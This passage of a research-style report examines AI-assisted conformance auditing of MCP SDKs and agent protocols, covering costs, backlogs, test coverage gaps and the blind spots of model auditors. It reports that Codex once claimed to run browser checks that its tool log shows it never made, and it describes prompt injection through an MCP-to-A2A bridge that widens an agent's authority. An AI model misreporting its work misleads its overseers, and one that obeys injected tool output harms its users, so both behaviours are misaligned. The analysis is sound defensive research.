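Checking a program without running it can also save a lot of time. Du and colleagues tried several model-based filters on 433 alarms from Tencent's checker, of which 328 were false. The best filter, which combined a language model with conventional code analysis, removed at least 94% of the false alarms. If a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to read each one, that would save 51 to 103 hours. None of the filters cost more than 12 cents per alarm, or $52 for the whole set. But the alarms concerned three standard kinds of programming error, such as dividing by zero, and a clause in a specification may be harder to judge.

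### What the figures leave out

The bills don't include the work of building the tools. Yang and colleagues needed a parser and a set of search queries for each programming language, and Sun and colleagues wrote a separate adapter for each SDK. Neither team says how long this took. Yang and colleagues' bill also covers only the clause checks, not the model-based filter that labelled nearly every omission exploitable.

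Someone also has to set up an environment where the software can run. Naziri and colleagues' three harnesses took half an hour each, which comes to about $90 in total at the assumed wage. Zhao and colleagues prepared a container with the source code and a working build for every program they tested. Their tool keeps notes on each program's build system and testing tools for later runs to reuse. In a test on the 96 real bugs, these notes reduced the cost per report by 7% and raised valid proofs from 56 to 65. Processor time is a separate expense. In their bug hunt, Naziri and colleagues ran the tests for each of 742 features for an hour on one processor core, but they don't give a price.

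The reported costs also mostly exclude failed and abandoned runs. Maaz and colleagues refined their prompt by inspecting earlier runs, but their reported cost covers only the final experiment. Naziri and colleagues generated each set of tests only once, because doing so with Opus 5 for both tools cost about $1,300. So nobody knows how much the cost or the number of bugs found would vary if they repeated the work.

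Measuring precision is itself expensive. In Long and colleagues' study, two developers each labelled all 1,000 failures. If each label took half an hour, evaluating an oracle that cost about $5 to run would have taken 1,000 hours of work, or $60,000. The developers may well have worked much faster. A project that skips this step has to guess $p$ in the formula.

None of these studies gives a cost for writing, reviewing and releasing the fixes. Fixing a missing range check may take only a line or two, while implementing a missing feature can add code that maintainers must support for years.

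## Can auditing keep pace with the growth of agent infrastructure?

Use of MCP has grown several times over in 2026, but the rules and shared libraries an auditor has to read have grown much more slowly. Whether auditing can keep up therefore depends largely on which part of the infrastructure needs auditing.

### Growth in use and growth in code

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its four top-tier SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives over 400 million for all SDKs, four times the level at the start of the year. It's hard to infer a growth rate from the earlier figures. Sun and colleagues cite 97 million for the Python and TypeScript SDKs alone, and Digital Applied's *MCP Dev Summit 2026 Readout* (2026) gives 110 million, from a keynote in April. Either downloads roughly quadrupled in three months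 or the later counts include more. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because an automated build adds to the total every time it reinstalls a library.

More downloads make a fault in an SDK more harmful, but they don't make the SDK take longer to audit. That depends on how often the specification and the code change. The specification has had five revisions, and the gaps between them have mostly widened:

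| Revision | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – |
| 26 March 2025 | 84 + 57 = 141 |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 |
| 30 March 2027 (planned) | 245 |

According to the Model Context Protocol project's roadmap, the next revision was originally due in December 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced that after March the project plans to release two revisions a year. The project assigns a new date only when a change breaks compatibility, and adds compatible changes to the current revision under the old date. The dates therefore understate the amount of change, so an auditor should keep a copy of the exact text.

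There are still ten official MCP SDKs, but their code changes much faster than the specification. The Ruby SDK alone had five releases between 16 October and 11 November 2026, according to its package page (Model Context Protocol, 2026). More than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP since its launch (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*).

Servers are far more numerous. Digital Applied put the number of public ones at over 10,000 around April 2026, excluding any that companies run internally. There are also other protocols to audit. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists A2A, ANP for finding and contacting agents across the open internet, AG-UI for connecting agents to user interfaces, and two different protocols called ACP.

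It's unclear how much of this code AI writes. In August 2026 the Model Context Protocol project said that many developers now build clients and servers by pointing an agent at its libraries, but it gave no figure.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

MCPGuard's results were recent by research standards, but they were out of date before the paper appeared in November. Sun and colleagues finished testing on 10 July 2026, using the November 2025 revision of the MCP specification. According to Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, the project had already fixed the contents of the next revision when it locked the release candidate on 21 May. That revision came out 18 days after testing ended. Version 2.0 of the Python SDK came out the same day (Real Python, 2026), whereas MCPGuard had tested version 1.26.0.

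The other audits are older. Yang and colleagues used the June 2025 revision of MCP, which is now two revisions behind. LogicHunter tested versions of the agent frameworks from mid-2025, and its paper appeared in July 2026. At two revisions a year, MCP would go through two revisions in that time. The delay matters more to readers who treat the paper as a list of current faults than to maintainers, who can receive reports long before a paper comes out.

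The old findings still apply to software that people haven't upgraded. Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026) promises bug fixes for version 1 of the TypeScript SDK for at least six months after version 2 ships. Version 1 of the Python SDK gets only critical bug fixes and security patches. A missing range check probably isn't a critical bug or a security flaw, so people who stay on that version may never get a fix.

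An audit tool can go out of date too. MCPGuard's TypeScript adapter inspects the SDK's message definitions. Version 2 of the SDK splits it into several packages, so someone will probably have to update the adapter before repeating the audit.

Old revisions also remain in use. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a database server that supports all five revisions. The server originally answered every client with the November 2024 revision, whichever one the client had requested, and OpenAI's Codex refused to connect. The server still rejects batched requests, even from clients that have agreed to use the March 2025 revision, which requires servers to accept them. The June 2025 revision removed batching, so an audit against only the latest text would miss this fault.

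Revisions can also expose old faults. While adding support for the July revision, pgEdge's developers noticed that every earlier version of the server had answered a request for a nonexistent resource with a success message containing an error description.

### Where the backlog forms

An audit has four stages: finding candidates, checking them, reporting the real faults and fixing them. Suppose faults reach one of these stages at a rate of $\lambda$ per week and the people or programs there can clear $\mu$ per week. Starting from a backlog of $B_0$, the backlog after $t$ weeks is

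$$B(t) = B_0 + (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

until it reaches zero. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the backlog keeps growing. If $\mu$ is larger, the backlog clears in $B_0/(\mu - \lambda)$ weeks.

For one pass over the ten MCP SDKs, Yang and colleagues' figures give the following amounts of work:

| Stage | Amount of work | Cost or time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 2,750 clause checks | $542 | Reported model fees |
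| Checking | 1,270 flagged clauses | 635 hours | Assumes half an hour each |
| Reporting | 1,265 potential risks | 632 hours | Their estimate of half an hour each |
| Fixing | About 1,109 real omissions | Unknown | No published rate |

Repeating the first stage every week would cost about $28,000 a year. Writing up the results of a single pass would take one person about 16 weeks full-time, so the search is not the bottleneck.

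A weekly audit would mostly find the same omissions again, and these need reporting only once. False alarms could be a bigger problem. Scaling up the reviewers' sample gives about 161 false alarms per pass. A reviewer could dismiss them once and keep a record if the same ones came back each week, but if they were all different, dismissing them would take about 80 hours a week, or two full-time reviewers, even if the software never changed. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the flags vary between runs. An auditor can limit the problem by rechecking a clause only when its text or the relevant code has changed.

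In the long run, the number of new faults matters most. Suppose each revision changes 70 clauses, about a quarter of the total, and the SDKs omit those clauses as often as Yang and colleagues' tool flagged the old ones. Checking them in all ten SDKs would cost about $140 and produce about 320 flags, about 280 of them real. People would need about 300 hours to check the flags and report the real faults. With two revisions a year, that is roughly a third of one person's working time, which a project of this size could spare.

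Fixing is harder to estimate. Two such revisions a year would add about 11 omissions a week to the existing 1,109:

| Omissions fixed per week, all ten SDKs together | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grows by about one a week |
| 20 | Clears in about 123 weeks |
| 30 | Clears in about 58 weeks |

The real rates could be very different. Top-tier SDKs are supposed to support a new revision before it comes out, so they may omit fewer of the new clauses. Many of the old omissions are optional features that maintainers may reasonably decide never to add. That decision would also clear them from the backlog, but somebody would have to make it.

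The Model Context Protocol project's tier rules set deadlines for only part of this work. Maintainers of a top-tier SDK must label a new issue within two business days and resolve a critical bug within seven days. A critical bug is a severe security vulnerability or a failure that prevents basic operations, so most missing checks don't qualify. An SDK can also lose its tier if issues remain unaddressed for two months. An auditor who sent a hundred valid but minor reports to one SDK's maintainers could therefore put its tier at risk, or encourage them to close reports quickly.

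### Tests that run on every change

A conformance test removes much of the repeated work, because SDK developers can rerun it after every change. The official SDK projects already run the conformance suite on their main branches and publish the results. Protocol changes now need tests before they become final, so the suite should keep up with new rules, although older clauses may remain untested.

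The published pass rates cover less than "100%" suggests. They leave out:

- tests for revisions that the SDK doesn't target
- tests marked as pending or skipped
- tests of experimental features
- tests of compatibility with old revisions, unless the SDK claims to support them
- tests under dispute

For example, the Model Context Protocol project announced that version 1.0 of the Ruby SDK, released just before the July 2026 revision, passed every scenario for the two revisions before July's. That score was accurate, but it did not cover the July revision, which soon became the current one. The Ruby SDK has since added full support for the July revision and become the sixth SDK in the top tier, with a 100% pass rate on both revisions that count towards its score (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

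Extensions, including MCP Apps and Tasks, which handles long-running work, don't count towards any tier. The July revision moved Tasks from the experimental part of the core protocol into an extension, though according to the roadmap it should eventually return to the core. Until then, an SDK can handle Tasks badly or not at all without losing its tier. This is a significant gap in the scores because new features are likely to have more faults than established ones.

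A single pass rate can also hide large differences within an SDK. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an official audit in August 2026 found that the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Nearly all the failures concerned authorization. The developers had already listed every failure as known, so the tests were useful for tracking unfinished work as well as finding faults.

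The score can also lag behind the suite. The project assesses tiers against a fixed release of the suite, so new tests don't affect an SDK's tier until a later assessment adopts a newer release. Using a fixed release gives SDK developers a stable target.

### Audits and fixes by coding agents

Developers who audit their own software before releasing it can fix faults without anyone having to write a report. Some now give their coding agents standard instructions for these audits. *MCP Audit*, from the error-monitoring software company Sentry, instructs the agent to choose a revision of the specification, normally the latest released one, and then check that the server advertises only features it supports. The agent treats draft rules as things to watch, but doesn't hold up a release over them unless the developer asks for draft compatibility.

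These instructions also need maintenance. They include checking the opening `initialize` exchange, which the July revision removed, although servers that support older revisions still need it. Sentry gives no error rates, and the directory that lists the instructions shows only 16 installs, so there is little evidence yet that they work well or that many developers use them.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have similarly automated part of their own assessments. The Ruby SDK's instructions describe a command for Claude Code that runs the conformance tests, checks response times and documentation, and writes a report for a tier application. The project's SDK Working Group still decides the tier.

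AI can also write fixes and check them against conformance tests. For this reason, after updating its own MCP server, GitHub (2026) recommended using its coding assistant, Copilot, with the official tests. But passing the tests doesn't prove that a fix is right. The AI-written patches for the Easter function and the chat application would both have broken correct code. If no existing test covers the behaviour, a reviewer has to catch such mistakes.

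AI-written fixes therefore save more time for the person who writes the patch than for the person who reviews it. The MCP roadmap describes maintainers' review time as "scarce" and prioritizes proposals in a few chosen areas. That passage is about protocol changes, but SDK maintainers also have to review code and support it afterwards, so faster fixes could lengthen the review queue.

### Making faults impossible

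Some faults wouldn't need auditing if the software's design ruled them out. The schema gaps are the clearest case. An SDK can lack a numeric range because somebody left it out when translating the schema into code by hand. A program that generates the code from the schema would include the range every time.

The MCP project's roadmap includes an experiment to generate a complete top-tier SDK from the specification, test it with the conformance suite, and work out which parts ordinary code can generate and which need a language model. If the specification is too unclear to generate working code from, the maintainers want to treat that as a fault in the documentation.

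MCPGuard's findings suggest roughly how many gaps generation could prevent. Of the 25 distinct gaps in the Python and TypeScript SDKs, 22 came from the schema. Five of those concern required fields or numeric ranges, and the other 17 concern text formats such as web addresses, which JSON Schema validators don't have to enforce by default. A generator that didn't enforce formats would prevent five gaps, and one that did would prevent 22. The version of the conformance suite that Sun and colleagues ran wouldn't distinguish between the two generators.

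A protocol can also make a fault impossible by removing the rule that could be broken. The July revision removed initialization, so servers that support only that revision can't wrongly accept a request before it. But removing a rule can create work elsewhere. The revision also removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, a short text that identifies the stored information. Park says the server should make handles hard to interpret, check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, and decide when it expires. Developers of many separate servers now have to do this correctly, whereas a shared SDK used to handle some of the work.

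The revision also requires HTTP requests to repeat the method name in a header, so that other software can route them without reading the whole message. Servers must check that the header and the message agree, which adds another check that developers could forget to implement.

Zou and colleagues propose a stricter design for permissions. Each party that passes authority to an agent signs a credential, which can only narrow the permissions in the one before it. An agent with permission to read a calendar couldn't give another agent permission to edit it, whatever the settings of the software in between. This would enforce the limit on delegation that A2A's specification leaves out. The proposal is a position paper and reports no performance tests or real-world use. Its guarantee also depends on the software that verifies the credentials working correctly, so that software would need to be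 audited too.

### How many decisions does an audit need?

The case that auditing will catch up is strongest for the official SDKs, because there are only ten, their shared specification will change twice a year, and checking every clause costs a few hundred dollars. Models are also getting better at the work. In Zheng and colleagues' test of a coding assistant, switching to a newer model nearly doubled the share of reported bugs that were real. AnyPoC's automatic checks greatly reduced the number of false reports that people had to inspect, though they missed about a third of the real bugs. This evidence suggests that bugs can be found and checked faster, but it has little bearing on how quickly they can be fixed.

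People may remain the limit on auditing because maintainers have to judge each report and fix the bugs they confirm. Maintainers had left more than a third of Naziri and colleagues' reports undecided, and had fixed only about a third of the new bugs they had confirmed. A better model could make those reports clearer, but it couldn't settle whether the Python SDK should send a notification automatically or leave that to the application, because that depends on what the maintainers want their library to do.

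But the 1,270 flagged omissions concern at most 275 clauses, because several SDKs often omit the same clause. If the project decided once for each clause whether an SDK or an application is responsible, it would need at most 275 decisions. At half an hour each, these would take about 138 hours, compared with over 600 to report every omission separately. A conformance test could then apply each decision to all ten SDKs. The project already does something like this for new rules, and extending it to the older clauses would be a one-off effort. The half-hour estimate may be too low for clauses on which SDK developers disagree.

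No central group can make such decisions for the 10,000 or more public servers. The reported cost of auditing one SDK is $54, and at that rate a single pass over 10,000 servers would cost about $540,000 in model fees. Most servers are probably much smaller than an SDK and would cost less. But if each audit produced just one candidate that took half an hour to check, people would need 5,000 hours to check them all. Many of the reports would then go to developers who have no agreed deadlines and may no longer maintain their servers. Audits by the developers' own agents would spread this work out, but only among developers who choose to run them.

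## What can an AI auditor fail to see?

A conformance audit can find only departures from the rules it starts with, and only in the parts of the software it examines. Audits by people have the same limits. Language models add others, because they may take their rules from faulty code, stop too early or repeat one another's mistakes.

### Software that conforms and is still unsafe

In April 2026 Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed over how MCP starts local servers. To use a server on the same computer, the host runs a command that launches it, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (stdio). The official SDKs run whatever command the application gives them. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the connection fails, but the command has already run.

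According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that let users enter the command for their own server. Anything users entered ran on the machine that hosted the program. The researchers suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's MCP code. LangChain and Anthropic both told them the behaviour was expected.

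OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten affected products, three of them patched, and reports that the researchers ran commands on six live services. Two of the ten products have the same vulnerability number, so one entry is probably a misprint. The paper's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is less certain, and OX Security sells protection against the problem.

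Anthropic replied that an attack requires "explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro. That answer applies to a code editor that asks before changing a configuration file, but less well to web applications, and in four of the ten products an attacker didn't need to log in. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but left developers responsible for using them safely.

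Anthropic has a good case, because a function that starts programs has to run commands, and the more obvious fault is in the application that passes it untrusted text. OX argues that tens of thousands of developers won't each discover the danger, whereas one change to the SDKs, such as a list of permitted commands, would protect them all. That protection might be incomplete, since Upsonic, one of OX's ten products, already had such a list and the researchers got around it.

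Whoever is right, an audit of the SDKs against the specification would report nothing, because the SDKs do what their designers intended. Sun and colleagues count something as a gap only if it involves a stated constraint, so an unwritten rule can't produce one.

Other protocols have similar omissions. Zheng and Zhang describe the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. It lets the agents read and write files. An agent has to check that the editor supports file access, but the specification doesn't restrict which files the agent can change, and asking permission before running a tool is optional. An editor that let an agent overwrite any file on the computer would therefore conform to the specification.

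An auditor can look for omissions like these by comparing the specification with an outside list of security principles, as Zheng and Zhang do. But somebody has to choose the principles, and as the stdio dispute shows, a protocol's designers may not accept them.

### Requirements that a test can't observe

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the protocol's July 2026 revision moved security enforcement from the protocol itself to endpoints and developers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a similar analysis by the internet company Akamai. The revision removed some risks, including those from the opening exchange, but a server can now leave its working state with the client between requests, where an attacker might alter it.

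The specification says that servers MUST protect the integrity of that state. The official conformance suite has no check for the rule itself, because its maintainers regard the protection as an internal choice that a test can't observe. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, which documents an independent implementation of MCP, reproduces the suite's reasons for leaving out this and many other requirements. The possible alternatives in the last column below are not from mcpkit's list.

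| Requirement | Why the suite has no check | What might work instead |
|---|---|---|
| Servers MUST protect the integrity of state they leave with clients | Internal to the server | Reading the server's code |
| Clients MUST keep refresh tokens, which they use to obtain new access tokens, confidential | Storage is internal, and the test connection isn't encrypted | Reading the client's code |
| Clients that poll a server MUST vary and lengthen the intervals | Client behaviour | Timing the requests as they arrive |
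| Intermediaries MUST return a suitable error when validation fails | The suite tests only clients and servers | A separate suite for intermediaries |
| Clients SHOULD show a meaningful error when registration fails | Part of the user interface | Looking at the screen |

Some of these requirements are easier to test than the suite's reasons suggest. For example, a test server could record when a client's requests arrive, so leaving out the rule about intervals seems to be a choice to save effort. The suite also tests the consequences of some requirements it can't check directly. It can't observe how a client stores its credentials, but it checks that the client never sends one authorization server's credentials to another.

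Language models are well suited to reading code, and reading code doesn't depend on what a server reveals, but the model has to receive the right code. MCPGuard found no relevant functions for 28% of the prose rules in the Python SDK and 30% in the TypeScript SDK. For all the other rules together, it gave the model only 115 of the Python SDK's 606 functions and 91 of the TypeScript SDK's 1,059. Sun and colleagues say, plausibly, that many of the remaining functions do auxiliary work such as converting messages, but the audit would miss any violation in them.

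If the skipped rules had confirmed gaps at the same rate as the rest, the audit would have missed only about one gap in each SDK. It probably missed more, because a missing feature is one of the main reasons a search finds no code.

### What a pass mark hides

mcpkit's server passes all 30 scenarios and 42 checks in the official suite. The Python and TypeScript SDKs had the same perfect totals when Sun and colleagues found gaps in them. The line for mcpkit's client gives a score of 0 out of 0, which contains no failures either.

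mcpkit also lists 12 recent changes to the protocol, with 159 requirements between them. The suite has checks for 79, excludes 78 and hasn't yet covered the other two. At least 18 of the exclusions are reasonable, because a later change made the requirement unnecessary or moved it to an extension. That leaves 141 requirements, of which the suite covers 56%. Software could pass every one of these checks and advertise a score of 100% when nobody had tested the other 44%.

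The status "pass" in mcpkit's table is easy to misread. According to mcpkit, it means that the suite has a check for every requirement it didn't exclude, not that mcpkit's software passed those checks. A change about caching has this status even though 13 of its 20 requirements have no check.

An audit report would be clearer if it listed skipped rules alongside passes and failures. For the prose rules in the Python SDK, MCPGuard's result would then be 2 confirmed gaps, 347 rules examined without a confirmed gap, and 136 skipped. Reporting only "two gaps found" would also be accurate, but a reader could easily assume the other 483 rules were fine.

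### Protocols that fail together

Auditing one protocol at a time can miss faults in how protocols work together. Zheng and Zhang's main example is a bridge between MCP and A2A that lets an agent use an MCP tool's output when deciding what to delegate to another agent. An attacker hides instructions in the tool's output, the bridge passes them on, and an agent on the other side gains more authority than anyone intended. The bridge's actions may not appear in either protocol's audit trail.

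Zheng and Zhang built small formal models of five such combinations and checked 21 security properties, of which only one held. The worst combination, a chain of tool servers in which one server forwards requests to the next, failed all five of its properties. Zheng and Zhang describe it as the most widely deployed of the five.

The paper concludes that protocols can be safe separately and unsafe together. This is well established in cryptography, but the bridge between MCP and A2A isn't a clean example of it. The paper itself reports that MCP's reference SDK doesn't sanitize tool outputs and that A2A sets no limits on delegation, so both sides had the relevant weakness before the bridge connected them, though the bridge makes the consequences worse.

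Suppose one protocol requires the user's consent for a sensitive action and another doesn't. A bridge can route the action through the second protocol without asking the user. Separate audits would find nothing wrong, because the first protocol's software requests consent whenever it handles the action, and the second protocol's software has no consent rule to break.

The evidence is still preliminary. With 20 of 21 properties failing, the results do little to distinguish dangerous combinations from ordinary ones, and Zheng and Zhang haven't yet published confirmation from real software. Testing combinations also takes more work as the number of protocols grows, since five protocols form ten pairs, not counting chains of two servers of the same kind. A practical test could follow one permission through a complete system and check that its scope never grows.

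### Faults that need a particular reply

Something similar happens between a language model and its harness, the program around it. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined by hand 3,037 bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. They found 255 faults (8.4%) that appear only when the model gives a certain kind of reply and the harness handles it badly.

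In one case, Codex had edited several files when its harness shortened the long conversation to a summary that left out the edits. The model then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. Someone who read only the harness code or tested only the model could miss the problem, because the summary function ran without errors and the model responded sensibly to the summary it received.

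No error or warning appeared in 108 of the 255 cases. The proportion ranged from 56 of 82 in Codex to 5 of 47 in LangChain, where most faults caused crashes. These figures are approximate because the two reviewers divided the reports between them after an initial sample and considered only reports that had attracted some discussion.

Users and developers often disagree about who should fix the faults that appear when a model gives an odd reply. Users tend to ask for safeguards in the harness, while developers may blame the model. An auditor therefore has no agreed rule about which odd replies a harness must handle.

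One partial solution is to replace the model with a script that returns awkward replies, such as a tool call with a missing argument. This makes the fault repeatable, which is difficult with a real model. It wouldn't help much with the lost edits, because that fault depends on how a real model responds to a poor summary. But a test can still compare an agent's account of its work with the log of its tool calls. In another report, Codex said it had run checks with a browser's developer tools, although the user had never given it access to them and the log contained no such calls.

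### Tests that approve the existing code

A human auditor with the same documents and tests could also miss any of these faults. Language models bring further problems, partly because they can write a plausible test from almost any source.

Where documentation is thin, a model may have to take the property it tests from the code. If that code is faulty, the test can require the wrong behaviour. For example, a test based on vLLM's faulty code for Gemma 3 could have required every layer to use only recent text. It would have passed while the fault was there and failed once somebody fixed it.

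Tests of existing behaviour can catch accidental changes, but they aren't evidence that the behaviour is right. An audit could count them separately by requiring a source for every property. Naziri and colleagues had a model trace 500 tests to their sources, and it named a source for 478. For 473 of these, a script found the quoted passage in the record of what the test-writing agent had read. A script can catch invented quotations this way, but somebody still has to judge whether the passage supports the property.

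Faulty software can also pass a test that discards evidence of the fault. One of the PostgreSQL tests in the same study generates queries and discards any that the database rejects. This avoids false alarms when the generator produces an invalid query, but the test can't detect when the database wrongly rejects a valid one. One of the Clang compiler tests has the same weakness, because it discards every program that fails to compile.

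### Stopping after the first bug

A model may also stop looking long before it has found every bug. Jing and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on PBT-Bench, their set of 100 problems with 365 planted bugs. When they asked it only for a test that fails, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%, and its average recall was 39%. It typically wrote two test functions per problem, compared with eight for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

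Opus 4.8's recall rose to 81% when it was told to write property-based tests and cover the whole documentation. It could evidently find more bugs, but had taken the original request literally. An auditor that reports one convincing bug may therefore have stopped searching once it found that bug. Asking the auditor to list the requirements it tested would make an early stop easier to notice.

### When models make the same mistake

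Naziri and colleagues used one Claude model to write their tests and another to decide which failures were false alarms. Developers also use coding agents to write MCP clients and servers, so models from one family could easily write the code, write the tests and judge the failures.

Suppose that the model writing the code and the model writing the tests each misread a share $m$ of the clauses, and that two misreadings of the same clause always agree. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of clauses that both misread is

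$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

The code is wrong for these clauses, but the tests pass. For a specification with 275 clauses and a misreading rate of 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Share misread by both | Clauses with faulty code and a passing test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent mistakes) | 1% | About 3 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | About 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | About 15 |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 10% | About 28 |

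A third model that judges failures can't help with these clauses, because there are no failures to judge. On other clauses, when a correct test exposes wrong code, the judge may dismiss the failure as a false alarm if it shares the code writer's misreading.

Taking several votes from one model doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their three votes don't establish correctness. Adding a model from a second vendor is a better safeguard, but still an incomplete one. Naziri and colleagues warn that agreement between the Claude and Google models that labelled their tests shows consistency rather than accuracy. Neither team measured how strongly the models' mistakes were correlated.

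The most reliable safeguards don't depend on a model's interpretation. For example, ordinary code can compare a numeric limit in the schema with the limit in an SDK. Such checks also help when outsiders have written text in code or documentation to influence an AI auditor. An auditor should treat that text as material to examine, never as instructions.

### How much do several models help?

PBT-Bench gives some idea of how often models miss the same bugs. Jing and colleagues ran eight models with two sets of instructions, one open-ended and one asking for property-based tests. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times and counted a bug as reliably found if at least two runs exposed it:

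| Combinations | Bugs reliably found (of 365) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, asked for property-based tests | 317 | 86.8% |
| The same, plus Sonnet 4.6 with open-ended instructions | 347 | 95.1% |
| All 16 combinations | 363 | 99.5% |

This is good evidence for auditing the same software in several ways, but less of the gain came from using different models than it appears from the last row. The best combination missed 48 bugs, and the other 15 combinations together found 46 of them. The same model found 30 of those 46 when given different instructions, and three other models found the remaining 16. Jing and colleagues added combinations in order of how many new bugs each contributed, so other models may also have found some of the 30, though no other single combination would have added more than 30.

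These figures also show that different companies' models miss some of the same bugs. With instructions to write property-based tests, Sonnet 4.6 missed 48 bugs and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 62. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about

$$365 \times \frac{48}{365} \times \frac{62}{365} \approx 8$$

In fact both missed at least 18, because even the best second combination left 18 bugs unfound. This implies a correlation of at least 0.2. Some bugs are harder for any model to find, so the correlation doesn't prove that the two models reason alike. It also can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula for misread clauses, because most of the misses seem to come from poorly chosen inputs.

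The 99.5% is a best case for other reasons too. Every planted bug contradicts the documentation and appears under repeatable conditions, which excludes missing rules, timing faults and programs that are unsafe together. Jing and colleagues also dropped problems that two reference models both solved completely, so the bugs aren't a random sample. A real audit with 16 combinations would also collect false alarms from all of them. PBT-Bench avoids this by counting a test only if it fails with the bug and passes once the bug is removed, but an auditor can't check that without knowing where the bugs are.

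### Failures that nobody reviewed

An automatic filter can discard real faults that the tests have already caught. In their bug hunt, Naziri and colleagues read every candidate before reporting it, but they didn't review the failures that their Claude filter had discarded. Maintainers rejected very few of the resulting reports, but they never saw the discarded failures, so the low rejection rate doesn't show how many of those were real faults.

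If a reviewer read 150 randomly chosen failures that the filter had discarded and found no real faults, the share of real faults among all the discards would probably be below 2%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At ten minutes each, this would take 25 hours. But if the filter had discarded 5,000 failures, 2% would still be 100 real faults, so a large audit needs a larger sample or a filter that discards less.

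### Do people read less code after an audit?

An experienced person might notice many of the faults above. A maintainer may know that a default is dangerous even though the specification permits it, or that two libraries don't work well together. If maintainers read less code because an audit found nothing, the audit could make software less safe even when all its findings are correct.

None of these audit studies measured whether this happens. It seems plausible, since maintainers have little time for review and a pass mark gives them an easy reason to move on. But an audit can lead people to examine code they would otherwise have ignored, as when the SDK developers reproduced the faults that Sun and colleagues reported.

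An experiment could test whether developers review code less carefully after seeing a clean audit result. Researchers could plant a fault that a conformance audit can't detect, such as an unsafe default that the specification allows, and ask experienced developers to review the code. One group would see a clean audit result first, and a second would see no result. The researchers would then compare how often each group found the fault and how long they spent reading. A third group could see the clean result with a list of everything the audit hadn't checked, to test whether the list makes people read more carefully.
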